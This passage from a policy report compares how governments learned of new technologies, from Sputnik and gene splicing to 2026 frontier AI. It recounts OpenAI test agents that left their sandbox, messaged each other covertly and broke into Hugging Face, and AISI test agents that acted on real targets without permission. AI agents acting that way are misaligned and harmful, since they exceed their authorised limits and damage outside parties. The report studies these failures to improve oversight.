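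The photographs could not have settled the missile question anyway, because the aircraft covered only part of a vast country and an Air Force general could always claim that there were more missiles in the part it had missed. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful Corona spy satellite narrowed the range of estimates in August 1960, but definitive proof came only with a satellite mission in late 1961. By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and won. A September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. On a tape quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, calls the gap a myth that did great harm, and Kennedy jokes that he was one of the "patriotic and misguided" men who had spread it.

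The lasting institutions came more from public alarm than from the Gaither panel. The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958, with a first appropriation of $520 million according to Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon's history *Where Wizards Stay Up Late* (1996). NASA, the civilian space agency, opened on 1 October 1958 and took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and a budget of roughly $100 million. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September, authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. These sums were much smaller than those in the Gaither plan, but ARPA and NASA still exist. ARPA soon lost its space projects to NASA and had to find other work. One of its later projects was a network that linked research computers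 across the country.

### Computer intrusion

In the 1960s universities and military contractors began to share large computers over telephone lines. Anyone who could dial in might read other users' files. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works closely with the Air Force, described the problem in an April 1967 paper. He then led a Defense Department task force, which reported in February 1970 that existing computers could not safely hold secrets while outsiders used them. The department kept the report classified until 1975.

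Specialists took the warning seriously. During the 1970s the armed forces hired "tiger teams" to attack their own computers, and the teams usually got in. But no top official took up the issue for 13 years. There was no victim to point to, and few senior officials used a computer.

*Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan's history of American cyber operations, describes how a film finally drew a president's attention to computer intrusion. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer, mistakes it for a game and almost starts a nuclear war. A few days later, in a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. The film's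 writers had consulted Ware, the expert who had been ignored.

Vessey's reply was the briefing that moved Reagan to act, and it shows that a leader may not need to understand a technology, in this case computer networks, to respond to it. Reagan had asked a question in front of his advisers, and someone with authority had to answer it.

Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. It made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of government communications and computers, under a steering group of senior officials. The NSA had the best code-breakers in the country, so it knew the most about weak systems. The directive went beyond military secrets to cover "sensitive" unclassified information, and it encouraged the government to help private companies protect their systems.

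Critics thought a spy agency was gaining power over civilian records. In 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that broadened the definition of sensitive information, and officials visited companies that sold database access to ask who their users were. Librarians, civil liberties groups and the database industry objected. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House committee on government operations, argued that the White House was writing rules in secret that Congress should have written. The administration withdrew the policy in March 1987.

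The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) responsible for setting security standards for unclassified federal computers. It required agencies to identify their sensitive systems, write security plans and train their staff. The NSA kept responsibility for classified and military systems and was to advise the bureau on the rest.

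This was only a partial reversal, because Congress moved the duty without moving the experts or the money, and the NSA had far more of both. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement on working together. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later complained that the agreement seemed to cede more authority to the NSA than Congress had intended. A similar split between the NSA and the Commerce Department remains in the 2026 arrangements.

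The computers remained vulnerable despite the rules. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which about 25 NSA staff played a hostile state. They could use only publicly available equipment and software, and the defenders did not know the attack was coming. Kaplan reports that the organisers had allowed two weeks for the attack, but the team was deep inside the Pentagon's networks within four days. The team only simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines. The NSA stood to gain from a frightening result, which is a reason for caution, but the team did break into the military's own computers.

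Eight months later, two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice broke into military computers during preparations for possible air strikes on Iraq. For a while officials feared that Iraq was responsible, and nobody in the Pentagon was clearly in charge of the response. In December 1998 the department set up a joint task force to defend its networks, an ancestor of today's US Cyber Command. Vessey had told a president 15 years earlier that the threat was real, but the department created an office to stop intruders only after a live demonstration and an actual break-in.

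### Gene splicing

Biologists handled gene splicing, also called recombinant DNA, largely without the White House. In October 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University reported that they had joined DNA from two viruses. The next year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to insert foreign genes into bacteria, which copied those genes whenever the cells divided. The technique could lead to cheap medicines such as insulin, but it could also let a common gut bacterium carry cancer genes out of a laboratory.

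Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, had raised that danger in 1971, before the technique fully worked. He heard that Berg's laboratory planned to put the DNA of a monkey tumour virus into *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human intestine, and telephoned Berg to object. Berg put the experiment off. In June 1973, researchers at a scientific meeting heard about the Cohen and Boyer method and then voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The journal *Science* published their letter that September.

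The academy asked Berg to lead a small group. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published the Berg letter, in which they asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The group admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that pays for most American medical research, to set up an advisory committee, study the hazards and write guidelines.

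NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, less than three months after the letter. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists but also a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause with safeguards matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, but to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The safeguards included physical containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

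NIH turned this into guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned six kinds of experiment. A scientist who broke them could lose federal money, so universities had a strong reason to comply. The rules did not bind companies that took no grants.

Some politicians wanted stricter controls on gene splicing. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted riskier gene-splicing experiments for three months while a panel of residents reviewed them. The city then allowed the work to go ahead under its own ordinance. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate gene splicing, but none passed. Many biologists who had supported the earlier pause lobbied against legislation, arguing that a statute would be harder to change than a guideline.

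In 1977 specialists reviewed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* and judged it very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a sealed laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The living bacteria did not infect the mice, although some forms of the joined DNA did when researchers injected it by itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and again in 1980. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special review.

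People still disagree about what the pause in gene-splicing research proves. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, came to regret it and thought the alarm had wasted time on imaginary dangers. Defenders reply that a short pause gave scientists time to gather the evidence that made it safe to relax the restrictions, and that visible restraint helped keep Congress from intervening. The NIH tests support Watson on the laboratory strain, but nobody had those results in 1974.

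Several features made the process fast. The scientists who understood the danger were also running the experiments, so they could pause without waiting for an order. Almost all of them relied on one funder. Nothing was secret, so critics could check the reasoning and the rules could change in public. The same features narrowed the agenda. The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons aside. At about that time the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, was secretly expanding its programme and recruiting molecular biologists to it. A voluntary pause among grant-holders could not stop a hostile state from doing this.

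### Intervals

In the table below, the numbers in brackets are months since the date to their left. The minus sign means the warning came before the capability.

| Case | Capability | First warning to someone able to act | Briefing or message that moved a principal | First lasting institution or rule | Months from capability to institution or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | December 1938, fission | October 1939, Einstein's letter (10) | October 1941, Bush and Roosevelt (24) | August 1942, Manhattan District (10) | 44 |
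| Sputnik | October 1957, launch | May 1955, National Security Council paper (−29) | November 1957, Gaither panel (30) | February 1958, ARPA (3) | 4 |
| Computer intrusion | April 1967, Ware's paper on machines in use | February 1970, Ware's task force (34) | June 1983, Vessey's reply (160) | September 1984, NSDD-145 (15) | 209 |
| Gene splicing | October 1972, joined DNA | September 1973, letter in Science (11) | July 1974, Berg letter (10) | October 1974, NIH committee (3) | 24 |

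In every row, it took at least twice as long to get from the first warning to the message that convinced a senior decision-maker as it did to get from that message to a new institution. The second step took between 3 and 15 months. Officials who want a faster response would therefore gain more from getting a good warning to the right person than from drafting faster. This pattern fits the theory that governments ignore most signals and then react in bursts.

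The numbers depend on the choice of dates. If the NIH guidelines count as the first real rule on gene splicing, the total rises from 24 months to 44. ARPA was created three months after the Gaither briefing, but Sputnik was the bigger reason for it. Computers have no clear starting date, because the danger grew with each machine connected to a telephone line.

### Three cautions

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous for the large events that followed. A historian looking for ignored warnings starts with the bomb or the satellite and works backwards to the person who was right. Some of the hundreds of other letters that reached Roosevelt in 1939 surely described weapons that could not work. A rule such as "act on the first warning" looks excellent when the sample contains only true warnings. Even among these cases, the rule would have worked badly in 1957, when acting in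 full on the Gaither panel's advice would have cost $44 billion, partly to meet a Soviet missile force far smaller than the panel feared.

The cases also differ in who owned the technology. The American government owned the atomic programme from research to the bomb, so Roosevelt could control it by deciding what to fund. NIH did not own gene splicing, but its grants gave it influence over almost everyone who practised it. Computers belonged to thousands of agencies and firms, and no directive covered them all. A frontier model belongs to a company that raised its own money and may know more about the model than any official does. A government can still buy, regulate, restrict exports or ask for voluntary cooperation, but it cannot just copy the Manhattan District or the NIH guidelines. Computer intrusion is probably the closest of the four cases in this respect, and governments responded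 to it far more slowly than to the others.

Alarms that came to nothing are less well documented. *Polywater* (1981), by Felix Franks, reconstructs one. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a new form of water that was thicker than ordinary water, boiled at a much higher temperature and appeared only in very narrow glass tubes. American laboratories repeated the result, the Pentagon paid for research, and in 1969 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had apparently closed the "polywater gap". One scientist warned in the journal Nature that the substance might convert all the water on earth to its own form. By the early 1970s chemists had shown that the samples were ordinary water with impurities from the glass and from human sweat, and in 1973 the leading Soviet researcher, Boris Deryagin, conceded this. The episode produced no agency or statute that would help preserve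 its history. Similar alarms may be recorded only in classified files, so their number is unknown.

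## Learning of a new capability before it spreads

In the four historical cases, the slowest step was getting a sound warning to someone who could act on it. Governments have less time for that step with frontier models, because developers produce better ones every few months. Governments can learn of a capability jump in five ways: the developer tells them, their own testers find it, their intelligence agencies see it abroad, another company reports it, or an incident reveals it.

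### Five channels

Developers normally learn of a new capability first because they test their models before anyone else can use them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. Reuters, citing CNBC, reported that about a week earlier Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned the heads of AI and security companies about the security of AI models. Together with Anthropic's talks with the government, this suggests that officials had at least a week's notice. Anthropic had conflicting interests, because calling a model too dangerous to release can make it seem worth buying but also invites restrictions. The government also learned of the December encryption discoveries from AI companies.

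A government's own testers can give an earlier but vaguer warning. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut that estimate internally to 4.7 months in February 2026. British officials therefore had about two months' notice before Mythos that progress was speeding up, but not that this particular model was coming. Mythos exceeded even the faster trend. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI has no product to sell, but it has an interest in keeping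 developers' goodwill and in persuading ministers that its work matters.

There are few public examples of intelligence agencies learning of a new capability early, because a success would normally stay secret. In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was helping China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, five months earlier, so the public warning gave no lead time, though agencies may have known more in private. A strong rival helps agencies justify larger budgets and tighter export controls, which gives them an interest in having one. They also have to protect their sources, so the officials they warn may see little of the evidence.

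Customers and competitors can notice what a developer missed or played down. Amazon's warning about Anthropic's Fable 5 led to a government order, but only after customers had the model. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells its own models.

A government that learns of a capability from an incident has no lead time, because the harm has already begun. An incident is hard to dismiss as marketing, but the people who know most about it may also have the most to lose. When OpenAI had to explain its part in the main incident of 2026, its executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing.

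### Who knew what in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or told | What they learned or told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Saw an agent exchanging messages in an unplanned way, and agents using the internet without permission |
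| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Investigated another alert and took the affected system offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Suffered the intrusion, which its staff detected and stopped |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face to law enforcement and the public | Reported an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose |
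| 17 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | Said that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI to the public | Disclosed its role |
| By 23 July | White House | An official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure |

The American government first heard of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, at least four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, so the authorities initially knew about the attack but not who was responsible.

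It is less clear when they learned the rest. An unnamed person quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said OpenAI had been in contact with the government since it learned of the breach. OpenAI confirmed the contact but gave no date. CNA's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers push kill switch* does not specify when Kratsios received his briefing. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI staff only after the public announcement.

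Accounts also differ on the first contact between the two companies. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* puts it on or around 20 July, citing a Hugging Face co-founder and three other people. OpenAI's August technical report dates it to 17 July. Both dates could be right if Reuters' sources did not count a customer's routine enquiry. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters account but did not identify them.

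OpenAI had missed several chances to raise the alarm itself. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face as early as May. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI said its incident-response leaders did not grasp in early July how significant the agents' messages to each other were. People familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff often ran several tests at once and sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

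The dates before the intrusion come mainly from OpenAI's own investigation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent assessment in August, but it mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour. Senator Josh Hawley accused the company of knowing that the agents had gone rogue and continuing anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. OpenAI's account partly supports him, since employees saw warning signs and let testing continue, but it does not show that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

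Shortly before the disclosure, Warner had proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to the NSA before release. Such a review would probably have missed the danger. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), was never intended for the public, and it was dangerous while its developer was still testing it.

Government testers can have the same problem. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without permission. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, not counting the time before anyone noticed. Because AISI is part of the British government, the government did not have to wait for a company to report the incident.

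### Missed warnings and false alarms

Officials can fail to act on a true report, which is a missed warning, or act on an untrue or exaggerated one, which is a false alarm. They can judge a report only by its evidence, which is often similar in both cases, so they have to decide how much evidence to require before acting. Requiring more means rejecting more false reports but also more true ones.

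Suppose an office receives 200 reports a year of dangerous new AI capabilities, and 10 of them are true. The base rate, or share of reports that are true, is 5 percent. The office can set a low bar and alert senior officials whenever one credible source makes a claim, or set a high bar and wait for confirmation. The results below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| | Low bar | High bar |
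|---|---|---|
| True reports that raise an alarm | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False reports that raise an alarm | 38 of 190 | 4 of 190 |
| Total alarms | 47 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 19% | 60% |
| Missed warnings | 1 | 4 |

The low bar catches nearly everything, but 38 of its 47 alarms a year are false, and a minister who hears that many false alarms may stop listening before the one that matters. The high bar avoids 34 of the false alarms but leads to three more missed warnings. On these numbers, the low bar is better only if a missed warning does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed warning about a model that can shut down hospitals might well do that much harm.

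The base rate matters as much as the bar. If only 2 of the 200 reports were true, the low bar would still produce about 40 false alarms, and about one alarm in 23 would be true. An office could judge evidence equally well in both years and look much worse in the second.

Better evidence can reduce both errors. An official who can have the model tested does not have to rely on how alarming a report sounds. A second, independent source also helps, but five newspapers repeating one developer's announcement add no evidence. An office can also set a low threshold for asking an analyst to check a report and a high one for interrupting a cabinet member. In the example, analysts would check 47 reports and forward only those that passed. This works if the checks take days rather than months.

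### How much changes during a review

AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. The February estimate of 4.7 months was for tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time, with a limit on how much text they could process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but AISI considers it unclear whether a faster one has begun. Anthropic's June estimate for AI tasks more generally was roughly four months, which is a reasonable working figure.

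If task length doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* days. With a four-month doubling time, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 (2<sup>1/4</sup>) during a 30-day wait. The table applies the formula to four waiting times and includes AISI's two earlier estimates for comparison.

| Doubling time | 30 days | 60 days | 116 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
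| 4.7 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |

Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government 30 days for a voluntary review. It also gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified benchmark that determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service gives the deadline as 1 August, which was 116 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. If the length of the longest tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it would nearly double in that time.

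The model under review stays the same during those 30 days, so the testers' findings about it remain true. But the best models elsewhere keep improving, and a benchmark designed around April's models may be too easy by August. Its designers should include tasks at least twice as long as the longest that current models can finish.

These figures measure task length, not danger. A model that completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack has failed, and a small improvement may let it succeed. Another model might double the length of exercise it can finish and still fail against a well-defended network. The latest growth rates are also the least certain, because once a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test suite, testers know that its limit is higher but not how much higher. AISI has warned that models are exceeding its existing benchmarks, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

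### A standing early-warning arrangement

To avoid losing time after an alarm, a government needs named contacts, with deputies, at each major developer, large hosting company and agency involved. They have to be reachable at weekends. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The government's own contact also needs clearance to hear from intelligence agencies and permission to speak to companies. On 16 July, such a person could have called the main developers, including OpenAI, which had taken a compromised system offline 11 days earlier, and asked whether any of their tests had recently gone wrong.

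Triggers agreed in advance spare a tired employee from having to decide whether something is worth a call to the government. They could include:

- an agent acting outside its test environment, even if the model is not meant for release
- a model completing a government test that no earlier model had completed
- a developer restricting or delaying a release because of what the model can do
- a sharp change in the government's own estimate of the rate of progress.

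The first of these would have required OpenAI to call in late May. It would also have caused some false alarms, because many escapes are brief and harmless. The agreement should therefore let a contact close a case quickly. An incident-reporting law can make the call compulsory, but companies and officials still need to agree on what counts as an incident.

The office should also log every report it receives, including those it dismisses, so that it can count missed warnings as well as false alarms. Each entry should include the date, the source, the exact claim, how likely officials thought it was, what they did, and a date for checking how it turned out. After a few years, the office could replace the invented 5 percent above with its own base rate and compare each channel's record. With only about ten true reports a year, it would need several years to tell whether a source was reliable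 or just lucky.

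## Testing models with classified information

When an official hears that a model may be dangerous, someone has to check the claim. Developers, outside companies and universities all test models. Governments have classified information that makes some tests more accurate, but when they use it, most of the people whom the results concern can't read them.

### What secrets add

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. If a model gives a detailed answer to a question about warhead design, probably nobody on its developer's staff knows whether the answer is correct, because the facts needed to check it are secret. A physicist at a government weapons laboratory can tell. She may find a mistake that would delay a bomb-maker by years, which makes the model less dangerous than it looked. She may also find that the model has worked out a secret fact from public ones.

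Threat intelligence, meaning what agencies know about real attackers, makes a test more specific. A developer can see how customers misuse its models, but not what a foreign spy service does on its own computers. An agency that watches such a service might know that the service's hackers can get into a power company's office network but can't reach the machines that control the grid. Testers can then find out whether a model would help with that step.

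The NSA also knows of unpatched weaknesses in real systems. Testers can build a copy of such a system on a classified network and let a model attack it. A company's practice networks usually contain weaknesses that are invented or already public, and the public ones may be described in a model's training data.

Developers know how they trained the model and which instructions bring out its best work, and they usually have far more computing power than a government office. If government testers use a model badly, it will look safer than it is. The testers therefore need the developer's help, even when they cannot tell the developer what they are testing.

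### How a classified test works

Testers can send questions to a model running on the developer's computers, but the developer might then be able to read the questions. Testers can instead copy the model onto a secure government machine. This protects the questions but creates a second copy of the developer's most valuable property, which a spy or a dishonest employee could steal.

Testers often want a version of the model that will not refuse dangerous requests. Developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When a model refuses, testers learn that the safeguard worked, but not what the model could do for an attacker who got around it. They still need the ordinary version to test how hard the safeguard is to get around.

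Specialists then write the tasks. Short tasks test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in one program. Long tasks run on a cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to carry out a whole attack. The tasks have to stay off the internet, because a model that has seen the answers in training will look more capable than it is.

Models respond differently each time, so testers run every task several times. They also set a budget, usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens a task in the tests it uses to compare models over time, and up to 100 million on its ranges. On the ranges, it found that the best models were still improving when they reached the limit, so a failure means only that the model did not succeed within the budget. Classified computers normally have no connection to the public internet, which makes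 it harder for an AI agent to attack an outsider by mistake but also deprives it of online help that a real attacker would have.

The testers need human results for comparison. AISI had experts attempt over a third of the tasks in its comparison suite and timed them. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. In a secret test the experts need security clearances, so fewer are available. In weapons tests, the most important question is also often how much a model helps a novice, and a novice who succeeds may leave knowing something the government wants to keep secret.

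Officials also have to choose a threshold, the result at which a model counts as dangerous enough for special treatment. Chance has a large effect when there are few runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model crosses the threshold if it completes an attack in at least 5 of 10 runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>,

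where *p* is the model's true success rate and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time would still cross the threshold in about 37 percent of such tests. One that succeeds 60 percent of the time would fall short in about 17 percent. With 50 runs and a threshold of 25 successes, these error rates drop to about 10 and 6 percent, but the test takes five times as long or needs five times as many machines.

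The report should state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how large the budget was, and what they did not test. Someone then has to write shorter versions for readers with lower clearances or none. Even a cabinet member with access to the full report may read only a page of it.

Large developers can afford to employ engineers with the security clearances needed to read the full report, but a small developer may learn only that its model crossed the threshold.

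### From the 2024 memorandum to the 2026 agreements

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that set out who should test models with classified information. Participation was voluntary for developers.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Commerce's testing centre | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
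| Chemical and biological weapons | Commerce's testing centre | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce were to draw up a plan |
| Models acting on their own | Commerce's testing centre | No specific assignment |

The nuclear work went to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes the agency's job as leading these tests for the whole government. The agency had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model at the right level of classification. It was also supposed to test models as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities the original model does not show.

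Biological and chemical tests needed more preparation, partly because a government that secretly asks AI models to help design a germ could seem to be developing a weapon. Biden's memorandum told the tests' planners to consider how to prevent that misunderstanding.

The centre, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, was to be the developers' main point of contact. Other agencies had 30 days after finishing an evaluation to share the results with the institute, as far as secrecy rules allowed. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to coordinate the work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.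 The members were to develop tests and assess risks together.

The NSA and the Energy Department had 120 days, until late February 2025, to develop their classified tests. By then Trump had taken office and revoked Biden's reporting rules for developers, but the taskforce survived. It also survived the centre's renaming in June 2025, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Officials seem to have found it easier to keep a working group going through a change of government than to keep legal duties in force.

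On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after a model's release and allow testing in classified environments. The earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Meta was not among the five companies.

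By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST does not divide the total into tests before and after release, so the total is a poor measure of how much warning the government was getting. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

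### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after two months of alarm about Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns defence. Section 2 gave the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to start improving their cyber defences. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also had to make it easier for states, towns, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools.

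The Treasury's clearinghouse, also due within 30 days, is meant to find and confirm software flaws, stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches, and decide which repairs are most urgent. Section 4 orders the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up testing arrangements, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Commerce's centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, but the order did not name it and gave the department only an advisory role.

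#### Section 3(a): the benchmark and the threshold

The agencies have to develop and maintain a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no score, task or amount of computing power that would let an outsider guess the threshold.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The list does not include the Commerce Department. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves a lot to their judgement.

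The definition covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing toxic chemicals. Other agencies could still test such a model through TRAINS.

#### Section 3(b): the voluntary framework

The agencies also had to design a framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be a covered frontier model. If it is, developers can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government jointly choose which organisations receive the model early as trusted partners.

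"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before everyone else does. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government's access would start on 2 August at the earliest, even if the public didn't get the model until October or never got it at all.

In return, the government has to protect the developer's trade secrets, guard against theft by its own employees, and accept limits on how it uses the model and what it discloses. The order has no procedure for a developer that does not come forward, and no criteria for trusted partners beyond the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

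#### Section 3(c): no compulsory licence

Section 3 does not authorize the government to require a licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse the review, release its model before the review is finished, or release it despite an alarming result.

This limit applies only to powers that someone might claim under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models later that month. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review therefore has to consider that the review's findings could lead another part of the government to use a compulsory power.

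The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can complain to the agency but cannot sue under the order.

### What an open test result tells a reader

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much a government can publish about a dangerous capability. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

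The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The AI Security Institute reported the test's limits in the same publication. The simulated company had no security staff defending it and lacked some of the defensive software that real companies use. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

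Mythos failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial machines. The published account includes this detail, so readers can tell that the failure doesn't show AI is unable to attack industrial systems.

Some weeks later AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If two equally capable models had ten runs each and nine successes in total, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 37 percent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

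Small gains in a model's reliability at each step can also greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. Suppose every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attack. To complete all 32 steps in 30 percent of runs, a model then needs a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step, because 0.963<sup>32</sup> is about 0.3. Raising that rate to 98.4 percent doubles the completion rate to about 60 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, but an official who sees only the final score could mistake a modest gain in reliability for a new ability.

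As the newer checkpoint shows, any review before release can become outdated. The developer may still be improving the model while the government tests it, so customers may receive a version that is better at hacking than the one described in the report.

The table compares what the public can learn from AISI's work with what it knows about the benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

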